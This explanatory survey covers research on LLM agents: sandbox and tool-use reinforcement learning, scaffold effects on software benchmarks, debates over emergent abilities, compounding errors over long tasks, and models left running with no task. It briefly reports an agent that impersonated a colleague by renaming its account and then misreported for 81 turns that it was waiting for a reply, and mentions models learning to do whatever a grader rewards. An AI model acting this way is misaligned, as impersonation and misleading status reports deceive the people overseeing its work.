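Cheng and colleagues used this method to find out whether a model could learn to use a computer from tasks that had nothing to do with computers. They call the training LLM-in-Sandbox-RL. The tasks were ordinary reading exercises based on encyclopedia articles, fiction, news, academic tests and trivia. The team stored the texts as files in the sandbox instead of putting them in the prompt. They split long documents into several files and added unrelated files as distractors when a text filled only one, so the model had to find the relevant material by itself.

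The reward followed simple rules. A multiple-choice answer earned credit if it was correct, and a written answer earned credit for sharing wording with a reference answer. A run that reached its turn or token limit without an answer earned nothing. The training was small by industry standards. Qwen3-4B received 150 updates, each based on 8 tasks with 8 attempts per task, for a total of 9,600 runs. Qwen3-Coder had a third as many. For comparison, the team trained other copies of both models on the same kind of tasks in text only, without a computer.

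The table gives each model's score in percent when it had the computer.

| Subject | Qwen3-4B before | After text-only training | After sandbox training | Qwen3-Coder before | After text-only training | After sandbox training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.5 | 33.1 | 53.3 | 41.5 | 40.9 | 42.7 |
| Physics | 25.6 | 26.0 | 30.3 | 28.9 | 29.5 | 29.3 |
| Chemistry | 49.3 | 50.4 | 63.3 | 54.0 | 57.1 | 56.7 |
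| Biomedicine | 9.4 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 18.2 | 15.6 | 17.6 |
| Long documents | 10.5 | 14.1 | 17.6 | 23.9 | 21.9 | 36.1 |
| Instruction following | 29.0 | 34.0 | 38.7 | 40.3 | 39.3 | 38.0 |
| Software (SWE-bench Verified) | 11.2 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 48.0 |

Qwen3-4B improved in every subject. Its mathematics score with the computer rose by 20.8 points, even though the training tasks did not target mathematics, compared with just 0.6 points from text-only training. However, much of that rise only brought the model back to the 46.0% it had scored without the computer before any of this training. After training, it scored 51.0% in mathematics without the computer. Using the computer then added 2.3 points in mathematics, 5.5 in chemistry and 7.3 in physics.

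Qwen3-Coder, which already used the computer well, gained 12.2 points on the long-document test, which was the most like its training tasks. Its average over the other five non-programming subjects rose by only 0.3 points, and its scores fell in two of them. The paper's description of consistent gains across subjects fits Qwen3-4B much better.

The training also shortened Qwen3-4B's average run from 23.7 turns to 7.0. The share of turns with file work rose from 2.9% to 7.3%, computation from 2.9% to 7.2%, and use of outside resources from 0.8% to 4.1%. But because the runs were so much shorter, the average number of turns with file work per run fell from about 0.7 to 0.5. Most of the turns that training removed involved none of these activities.

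Some of the benefit remained when the models had no computer. Qwen3-4B's text-only score in mathematics rose by 5.0 points, compared with 2.5 after text-only training. Qwen3-Coder gained 3.8 points in mathematics and 4.2 in biomedicine, while the other changes ranged from +2.0 to −3.0. Cheng and colleagues argue that habits of checking carried over from the sandbox. Phrases that suggest checking, such as "let's verify", rose from 20 to 37 per answer in Qwen3-4B. They barely changed in Qwen3-Coder (0.77 to 0.88), yet its text-only scores improved by a similar amount on average. Counting such phrases also doesn't show whether the model checked anything.

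Comparing training data helps show which part of the method mattered. Qwen3-4B averaged 26.1% across the six non-programming subjects with the computer before training.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Average score with the computer |
|---|---|
| None | 26.1% |
| Programming tasks, in the sandbox | 26.3% |
| Reading tasks, text only | 28.4% |
| Reading tasks in the sandbox, documents in the prompt | 31.4% |
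| Mathematics problems, in the sandbox | 34.1% |
| Reading tasks in the sandbox, documents in files | 36.1% |

The reading tasks alone added 2.3 points, and having a sandbox during training added three more. Moving the documents into files, so that the model had to look for them, added nearly five. Programming tasks gave the best result in programming (17.4%, compared with 12.8% for the reading tasks with files) but did almost nothing for the other subjects, so practice with a computer doesn't necessarily produce a general skill. These results come from single training runs of one small model, and the methods could rank differently with another.

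### Models that learn to run code

Other experiments measured how tool use changed as models were rewarded for right answers. In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) trained base versions of Qwen2.5-Math, which had been through pretraining but not the usual later training, on 28,740 competition problems. The model attempted each problem 16 times and could run one program per attempt. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Within 100 training updates, the share of answers containing code rose from 40% to 80%, and more of the programs ran without errors.

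The starting figure of 40% reflects a habit the model already had, as well as the prompt, which asked for reasoning combined "with programs". Training with the reward then doubled that figure. On a 2024 competition with 30 problems, the larger model scored 43.3%, about 14 percentage points (or four problems) more than the same kind of training achieved without a tool. Li and colleagues also tried penalising programs that failed to run, but this didn't improve the scores. They suspect that the penalty encouraged programs too simple to be useful.

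*Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to the general Qwen2.5-7B base model, without examples of tool use. The share of answers with code fell at first, probably because the early programs were poor, then rose to 89%. More than 90% of the correct answers that used code ran only one program, even when more were allowed. The model trained with up to 20 code runs per answer averaged 31.0% across seven sets of competition problems, compared with 22.7% for one trained without code runs. The advantage was less clear for models with 32 billion parameters, where the versions with tools scored between 34.2% and 39.3% and a text-only model scored 35.9%.

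The same experiments show that giving a model a tool isn't enough to make it use the tool. The ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-7B had access to code execution but used it in none of its answers, while the chat version specialised in mathematics used it in 95%.

Reinforcement learning can lead a model to write better programs as well as more of them. In *ReTool* (2025), the average program became nearly five times as long during training. The model also began to repair programs that had failed to run, although its training data contained no examples of this.

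Rewarding right answers doesn't always increase tool use, though. *Mirage or Method?* found that this reward made Qwen2.5 write less code. The model apparently wrote the code as part of its reasoning and had no way to run it, so the code had no advantage over ordinary sentences. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model could zoom into images and draw on them. When rewarded only for accuracy, it often skipped these tools and guessed from the original picture. Adding a reward for using the tools increased calls, but many were redundant, and the model often gave its answer before making them. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of 0.1 for right answers that included a tool call. The bonus increased calls both on questions the model could already answer and on those where it needed help.

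Training can also make a model use tools more than a task needs, as expected when every step of a successful attempt gets equal credit. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), training raised Qwen2.5-7B's tool-call turns per mathematics problem from 2.2 to 6.8, more than the researchers estimated were needed for correct answers. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents on data in which a misleading cue accompanied the tasks that called for a web search. In one setting, the agents' rate of needless searches on mathematics problems was then 23.4% with the cue and 1.7% without it. An extra reward for using tools only when necessary removed the effect. More tool calls after training are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned when a tool is useful. A model may also learn to do whatever the grader rewards, which bears on the later question of goals.

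A model's accuracy can improve during training for reasons that have little to do with the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments that gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. One possible explanation is that the training algorithm amplified Qwen's existing tendency to reason in code. Another is that Qwen had already been trained on the test problems, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of them from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains also largely disappeared on a newer competition. Researchers haven't settled on an explanation, but an experiment on a single model family can't show what models in general learn from a reward.

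### What the scaffold changes

In 2024, Yang and colleagues made the best-known early case that the scaffold, the software around the model, affects performance. They tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 software problems with a plain Linux shell and with SWE-agent, which adds extra commands. One command showed 100 lines of a file at a time. Another replaced a range of lines, displayed the result and rejected edits that contained certain errors. When both prompts included a worked demonstration, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of the problems with SWE-agent and 11.0% with the shell. Without the demonstration, the figures were 16.3% and 7.3%. SWE-agent's interface added seven to nine percentage points. The paper's headline figure is higher, at 10.7 points, because it compares SWE-agent with a demonstration to the shell without one.

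Details of the interface affected the score. Without the editing command, it fell from 18.0% to 10.3%. Showing whole files instead of 100 lines lowered it to 12.7%. A search tool that displayed matches one at a time gave 12.0%, worse than the 15.7% with no search tool, because the model tended to page through every match until it ran out of budget or context.

Results with recent models look quite different. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a shell, and its instructions and tool definitions take up about 800 tokens, compared with 16,600 in Claude Code. Liu and Han also repeated identical runs, which earlier comparisons had seldom done. This matters because the same model in the same scaffold solves somewhat different problems each time.

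On 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a typical repeat run with the same model and scaffold (the software around the model) changed the outcome of 13% of the problems. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. The models edited nearly the same files after a scaffold switch as after a repeat. On a set of 445 problems, which four of the models attempted, the scaffolds Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

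There were exceptions in both directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the larger set. A likely cause is that OpenCode didn't ask the model to continue when a reply reached the length limit. Of the 34 runs that ended this way, 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hard problems in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. Costs were almost the same across scaffolds for some models but differed by a factor of three or four for GLM-5.3-Flash.

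*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. These shares depend on the tasks, models and scaffolds tested. Including a very weak model or a broken scaffold would have raised the share for that factor.

One reason for the change since 2024 is that stronger models need less help with this kind of work. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares published scores on SWE-bench Verified. The elaborate scaffold OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet. In the paper's own tests on a harder set of software repairs, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, however, OpenCode helped the mid-strength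 ones most.

The scaffold still mattered in ProgramBench, where an agent must write a whole program from scratch and can run a finished version for reference. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 52.3% in Claude Code, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1% and 52.8%. Hu and colleagues then added features to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. Dedicated file tools raised Qwen's score by 4.6 points. Automatically shortening the history lowered it by 4.9 points, probably by removing requirements the model still needed. The largest gain, 5.9 points, came from helper agents with specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the reference.

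Those helpers contain a good deal of human knowledge about the task. In one case, the model had to recreate `jq`, a program for processing structured data. It ran the reference program 133 times in the basic scaffold and passed 24.7% of the tests, but with all the added features it ran it 43 times and passed 68.2%. Part of the strategy for studying the program came from the people who wrote the scaffold.

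Some published gaps between scaffolds are much larger. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of software problems in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold. Public data don't show which feature caused the difference. Poor integration alone can have an enormous effect. Liu and Han cite a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A scaffold that loses commands or files can ruin any model's score, but among scaffolds that work properly, differences on familiar repair tasks are mostly small.

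### Why the sources are hard to separate

The contributions of the model, its training and the scaffold cannot be added up, and results in *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) show why. The paper reports tests of Qwen3-30B before and after further training on recorded agent runs, all from OpenHands. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified problems solved.

| | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
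|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| After the training | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |
| Gain | 24.5 | 19.2 | 8.2 | 6.4 |

The value of the training ranges from 6.4 to 24.5 points, depending on the scaffold. From the lowest score to the highest is 35.7 points. Moving the original model from mini-SWE-agent to OpenHands accounts for 11.2 of them, and training the model but leaving it in mini-SWE-agent accounts for 6.4. The other 18.1 points appear only when the trained model runs in the scaffold that produced its training data. Nothing in the data assigns them to the training or to the scaffold. (The OpenHands scores come from published reports, so some settings may differ.)

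In another case, training made a model worse outside its usual scaffold. The trained version of Qwen3-32B scored 52.6% in OpenHands but only 8.4% in OpenCode, where the original model had scored 18.4%. It wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode couldn't read. Thangarajah and colleagues suspect that models also learn planning habits specific to a scaffold, such as when to stop exploring and start editing. However, a model they trained on planning examples from Claude Code improved in other scaffolds, so some of what a model learns in one scaffold carries over.

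Outsiders have particular trouble separating these causes in commercial models. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI develops the model and a scaffold together, and trains the model on tools like those in its product. Outsiders can estimate the scaffold's effect by putting the finished model into another one. But they can't obtain the same model without its reinforcement learning, so they can't tell how much of the remaining behaviour comes from pretraining and how much from later training. Companies' published scores don't resolve this. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reported results often differ in model version, reasoning settings, number of retries and undisclosed details of the scaffold.

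In Liu and Han's test of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code had no lead on the 45 hard problems and a lead of about two points on the larger set, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic's own scaffold therefore contributed little to that model's success rate on these tasks. Scaffold design may still have mattered for earlier Claude models. Hu and colleagues suggest that companies may have trained recent models specifically on this kind of software repair, in which case the models may now do unaided what earlier ones needed a scaffold to do.

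## Is it right to call this behaviour emergent?

Cheng and colleagues write that the abilities their models showed in the sandbox "emerge naturally" when a model interacts with a computer. "Emergent" could mean here that nobody programmed the behaviour, that nobody trained the model for it, or that it appeared abruptly as models improved, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

You can tell whether anyone programmed a behaviour by reading the scaffold's code and the prompt. By that test, nobody programmed the use of OPSIN in Cheng and colleagues' chemistry task, but people did write the agent loop and the instruction to run code.

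Finding out whether anyone trained for a behaviour is hard because it requires the training data, the rules for rewards, and ideally a version of the model trained without the relevant material. To test whether the behaviour appeared abruptly, researchers need a series of models, or versions of one model saved during training, and a score that measures partial progress. According to *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024), the best-known research on emergence is about sharp, unpredictable jumps in ability rather than abilities that nobody intended.

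### The dispute over sudden abilities

That research began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defined an ability as emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples. In one, versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored close to zero at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers below 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then scores rose sharply. In another, prompting models to reason step by step only began to beat ordinary prompting at about 100 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues also pointed out that pretraining didn't explicitly include these tasks, which is a separate claim from saying that the abilities appear abruptly.

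Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring could create the jump. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the average number of correct digits rises from 2.5 to 4 to 4.75, but the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. On a 20-question test, a model with p = 0.5 would score zero about half the time.

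When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong tokens in GPT-3's arithmetic instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly as models got larger instead of jumping. With larger test sets, even the small models scored above chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities recorded for BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under one of two metrics that gave no partial credit.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found it incomplete, because some jumps occurred on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose an answer. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too. The jumps they examined in LaMDA, a Google model, disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. They argued that some reported emergent abilities were not real, but did not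 deny that language models can have such abilities.

Later experiments found jumps in performance that remained when the scoring method changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two sets of exam questions and found the same turning point with the Brier score as with ordinary accuracy. The turning point came when the models' prediction error in pretraining fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition from different random starting values and found that the models' results formed separate clusters even under a continuous score.

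Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed such a jump within single training runs. They used ten copies of each size of Pythia, a family of small open models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the right next number stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. The timing varied randomly between copies. Some of the smallest models never learned the task, but all ten copies did at each of the two largest sizes. The researchers also tested the role of attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. When they inserted the patterns from just after the jump into the version from just before it, that version gained most of the improvement.

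These are tiny models predicting one token, which is very different from an agent repairing software. Because the timing is random, an average over many skills can also rise gradually even if each skill appears abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all.

There is less evidence about agents. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) found that larger models did better at research tasks, but it compared only three sizes of its own model, too few to distinguish gradual improvement from a sudden jump. Its 30-billion-parameter model, with extra pretraining for agent work, scored 48.9%, ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 (43.0%) and Kimi-K2 (29.6%). A size threshold for agent ability would therefore mean little without specifying how the model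 was trained. *PACE* (2026) argues that scores on agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench can in principle be predicted from cheaper tests of planning, coding and checking. If so, those scores lack the unpredictability that Wei and colleagues included in their definition of emergence.

### Small errors over many steps

The formula for five-digit answers also applies to agents, with steps in place of digits. Suppose a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p whatever happened before, and a single mistake ruins the result. The probability of success is

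P = pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Length at which success is about 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | practically 0% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The last column comes from solving the formula for n, which gives n = ln(0.5)/ln(p). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. An improvement in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is barely visible on a test of single steps, but it raises success over 100 steps from 37% to 90%.

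The change can look abrupt or gradual depending on what one plots. Success on tasks of a fixed length stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. The length of task a model can manage grows steadily, by a factor of ten each time the per-step error rate falls by a factor of ten. In arithmetic, a researcher can avoid the jump by giving credit for each correct digit. But for many computer tasks, all-or-nothing scoring reflects what the user needs, because a flight is either booked or not. For these tasks the jump in usefulness is real, even though gradual progress explains it.

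### Recovery and feedback

An agent can often correct a mistake before it ruins the task. Let ε be the probability of a mistake at each step and r the share of mistakes the model notices and repairs. If a repair is complete and costs nothing, only ε(1 − r) of the steps cause lasting damage, so

P = (1 − ε(1 − r))ⁿ.

With 99% accuracy per step, ε is 0.01. If the model repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, r is 0.9 and lasting mistakes occur in 0.1% of steps. Over 100 steps, it succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 37% if it couldn't repair any mistakes. A model that couldn't recover would need 99.9% accuracy per step to do as well. Raising r to 0.95 halves the rate of lasting mistakes and increases the success rate to 95%.

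The repair rate depends on both the computer and the model. The computer must reveal the mistake, for example through an error message or a failed test, and the model must respond correctly. Suppose one model repairs half of the revealed mistakes and a better one repairs 95%. The table shows their success over 100 steps when both have 99% accuracy per step.

| Mistakes the computer reveals | Model that repairs half of them | Model that repairs 95% of them |
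|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 40% |
| 95% | 59% | 91% |

The better model gains only 2 points when the computer shows little and 32 points when it shows nearly everything. A small improvement in how a model handles error messages, repeated over a hundred steps, can therefore turn an unreliable agent into a useful one. This may partly explain why the same sandbox helped strong models but often hurt Qwen3-4B.

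Without feedback, models are poor at finding their own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long tasks, reports that self-correction without outside information doesn't reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in 2,518 recorded agent runs. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in about one run in seven.

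After a first mistake, the agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs overall, 72% of those in software repair and 19% of those in terminal tasks. The software agents overlooked the mistake in their reasoning in 76% of cases, so Rahman and colleagues credit failing tests and error messages for the recoveries. The two groups of tasks also differed in difficulty and in the models used, so the comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Both rates are well below nine in ten, but a run may contain several mistakes, so the agents probably repair a higher share of individual mistakes.

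Feedback also doesn't help if the agent ignores it. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They also describe an agent that had to ask Alex Turner, a colleague in a simulated company, for information. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The 95 runs were all failures, so they don't show how often agents use such evidence successfully.

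### Do real errors follow the formula?

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that all steps are equally hard. Sinha and colleagues tested long runs with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt listed common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, without tools. Qwen3-32B almost always got the first step right, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per step would produce that result, but the model was more accurate than that on the first step, so its accuracy must have fallen as the run continued.

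To find out why, the team replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even after a perfect history, the smaller models did worse than on the first turn, so length alone reduces their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. These were new mistakes, because the team counted an addition as correct if it followed from the previous total, even when that total was wrong. Models with more than 200 billion parameters almost eliminated the effect of length, but they still did worse when their history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

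Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. Or they may have treated each turn as new, because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the prompt. Telling models to recheck their totals gave mixed results. Some used up their context window sooner, and others made arithmetic errors while checking.

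The formula pⁿ counts a run as failed at its first mistake, so it doesn't matter whether that mistake leads to more. It does matter when recovery is possible, because a model whose accuracy drops after a mistake is less likely to repair it, and so r may be lowest when the agent most needs to recover.

Errors also cluster in real agent runs. Rahman and colleagues found that after a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software repair and 5.3% of the time in terminal tasks. After a wrong step, those rates rose to 40.4% and 58.1%. Some of this difference could come from hard tasks on which an agent makes mistakes throughout, rather than from one mistake causing the next. The experiments with edited histories rule out that explanation for adding numbers, but recorded runs alone can't rule it out for software repair or terminal tasks.

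The assumption of equal steps also fails. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 0.758⁴ ≈ 33%, but the model completed 22.2%. The paper attributes the gap to errors that lead to further errors. However, if errors only clustered in this way, the model would succeed more often than the formula predicts, because the same number of mistakes would fall in fewer runs. A better explanation is that the longer tasks have harder steps. GLM-4.5 Air, for example, failed before finishing the first part of the task in 1% of the short tasks and 25% of the longest ones.

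A constant failure rate also fits the data poorly when tasks are measured by how long they take a person. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of that time. He has since concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the rate probably falls. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time on half of its tasks and 95% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate drops to 46% over the first 100 steps but only to 41% over the next 100, even though no task gets easier. The formula therefore helps show how gradual gains can add up, but it is poor at predicting how a particular agent will do.

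### Tool use in current models

Only the claim that nobody programmed the behaviour clearly holds for tool use in current models, and only for the individual steps. This is also not specific to agents, because nobody programs the lines of a poem that a language model writes either.

Companies train their models to use tools, so it is wrong to say that nobody trained for tool use in general. Some training now also targets recovery from mistakes. *ReflectPO* (2026) aims to train a model to notice that it has gone off course and correct itself. It does this by comparing the outcomes of different branches of a run and looking for places the agent keeps returning to.

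Particular methods may still be new. In the ReTool experiments, for example, a model began repairing programs during training. Nobody had demonstrated this, but the training encouraged it because repairs led to right answers, which were rewarded. With commercial models, outsiders usually can't check whether the training included a particular method.

An agent's success on long tasks can rise steeply even if its accuracy and its ability to recover from mistakes improve only gradually. The transcripts in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) suggest that newer models were much better than an early GPT-4 at changing course after a mistake, but they don't show whether this skill developed gradually or suddenly. To find out, researchers would have to follow one model through training and measure how often it responds correctly to an error message, separately for easy and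 hard tasks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, also recommends varying the prompts and looking for changes inside the model that precede the visible jump.

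## What do models do without a task or instructions?

Every run described so far began with a request. Some researchers instead leave a model running with no task to see which activities it chooses. Others measure how well a model gathers information by giving it a game without telling it the rules or the goal, so it has to discover both by trying things.

### Eighteen runs with no task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six commercial models in a modified agent loop. When a model stopped calling tools, the software started another cycle instead of ending the run, and returned the model's last message to it as a private note. Each run lasted ten cycles. The model's only tools let it write, read, search and delete entries in a memory that persisted between cycles, and send messages to a human operator, who replied but did not start conversations. The prompt included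 the line, "You have no external task and can do what you want."

Six models did three runs each. The model carried out a project in seven of the 18 runs, ran experiments on itself in four, and reflected on its own nature in seven.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Reflection on its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
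| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one of the projects, OpenAI's o3 set out to build a knowledge base and picked ant colonies as its first subject. Ants mark good routes with a scent called pheromone, and programmers have copied this in algorithms that search for short paths. In cycles 3 to 5, the model proposed a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes and outlined the algorithm. In cycles 6 and 7, it derived equations for a toy case with two paths and connected the idea to reinforcement learning, where the marker would act as a penalty on dangerous actions. It then planned a simulated grid experiment and wrote a Python script for it. In the last cycle, it traced the script step by step in text, predicted that the version with the penalty would fail far less often, found four bugs and ended with a plan to fix them.

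The steps follow from one another over ten cycles, which is more than AutoGPT usually managed in 2023. But the model couldn't run the script, so it couldn't test its prediction. It found the bugs by rereading its own work, and it's unknown how many it missed.

The models' experiments on themselves were simpler. In one run, Gemini predicted that its first action in cycle 9 would be to message the operator. It read its own memory instead, and afterwards tried to predict only the category of its next action. In another run, Opus began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks are replaced. It went on to Gödel's theorems and chaos theory, and kept returning to what kind of thing it was itself.

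### What the runs can support

We can learn little from the models' constant activity, because the prompt described each one as an autonomous agent "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to "proactively choose what to explore". If a model had replied that it had nothing to do, it would have received another cycle. The subjects the models chose are more informative, because they chose differently despite getting the same prompt.

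Three of the six models stayed with one pattern in all their runs. Randomly assigning the 18 results to the models would give three or more models a matching set each only about 1% of the time. That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because Szeider derived the categories from the same runs and some cases are borderline. Grok's "project", for example, was a system for simulating emotions, and Szeider admits it had philosophical undertones.

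The runs also used very low temperatures, between 0.0 and 0.2. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely one, which makes repeated runs more alike. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Grok ran at 0.0 and still produced all three patterns.

The operators are a bigger problem. Opus, Sonnet and Gemini wrote to them most, averaging 5.3 to 8.3 messages per run, and none of their nine runs became a project. GPT-5, Grok and o3 averaged 2.3 messages or fewer and produced all seven projects. Models inclined to philosophise may simply send more messages, but the replies did change what some models did. When Gemini asked about its purpose, the operator answered that the aim was to see "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate, and the model then chose emergence as its first topic. In the Opus run, the operator's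 objection to an argument about Gödel led the model to scientific theories, and a remark that the operator was mortal led to its closing thoughts on finitude. Repeating the runs with no operator, or with one fixed reply, would show how much of the pattern comes from the models.

Szeider attributes the patterns to training on human writing and does not claim that the models are self-aware. The paper suggests that training biased GPT-5 and o3 towards finishing tasks and producing deliverables. That is plausible, but because these are commercial models, the runs can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. The models' statements about themselves are poor evidence about what a model is, because they varied with both the model and the history it was given. Szeider had each model take over all 18 histories and rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human).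 GPT-5, o3 and Grok gave their own histories 1.0 on average, while Gemini and Sonnet gave theirs 8.3. But Grok gave Sonnet's histories 9.3.

No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session. The lack of requests is somewhat informative, since the models could have written to the operator. But their memory and message channel gave them no way to escape, so we can learn almost nothing from the lack of attempts.

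### Open-ended runs with a computer

A fuller test would give the model a shell and leave it alone for days. Published work comes close but gives the model more direction than Szeider did. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session on a user's computer that began automatically after the user had been away for 30 minutes. The agent could inspect the machine, write reports, build tools and do reversible maintenance. A policy prohibited payments, publishing and destructive changes. Nobody gave the agent a task that night, but it chose its tasks from "patrol" and self-improvement routines that its developers had already written.

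*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) changes the agent loop so that the model sets its own task after reading the user's prompt and feedback. The model then solves the task with the usual alternation of reasoning and action, and stores a summary that it can look up in later runs. The paper acknowledges that no agent is open-ended in an absolute sense. It aims for a system that appears to choose its own goals despite the limits in its code.

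Neither system tests Szeider's finding, since neither compares several models under one neutral prompt. Nobody seems to have published a replication of the 18 runs. Szeider recommends longer runs, other tools and open models. Open models would also let researchers compare versions of a model from before and after the later stages of training.

### The price of finding out

An agent in an unfamiliar place has to decide when to try something new and when to use what it already knows. The standard example is the two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines. Suppose you know that machine A pays one coin on 50% of plays. Machine B is new, and it is equally likely to pay one coin on 70% of plays or on 20%. B's average is 45%, so a player who thinks only about the next play always picks A and wins about 50 coins in 100 plays.

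A second player first tries B ten times and keeps playing it if it pays at least five times. The ten trials bring in 4.5 coins on average, half a coin less than ten plays of A would. A good B passes this test 95% of the time, and a bad one only 3%. Over 100 plays, this player averages 57.6 coins.

How much to explore depends on how long the game lasts. With only 12 plays, the same ten trials lead to 5.7 coins instead of 6. A player can also explore too much. One who tests B 50 times before deciding learns hardly anything extra and finishes the 100 plays with about 52.5 coins.

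A player who explores too little can get stuck on the worse machine for good. Suppose both machines are new, and one pays on 60% of plays and the other on 40%. The player tries each once and then always picks the one with the higher average so far. In 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of games, the better machine fails on its single trial and the worse one pays. The player then never goes back to the better machine, because its average stays at zero and the worse machine's average, after one win, is always above zero.

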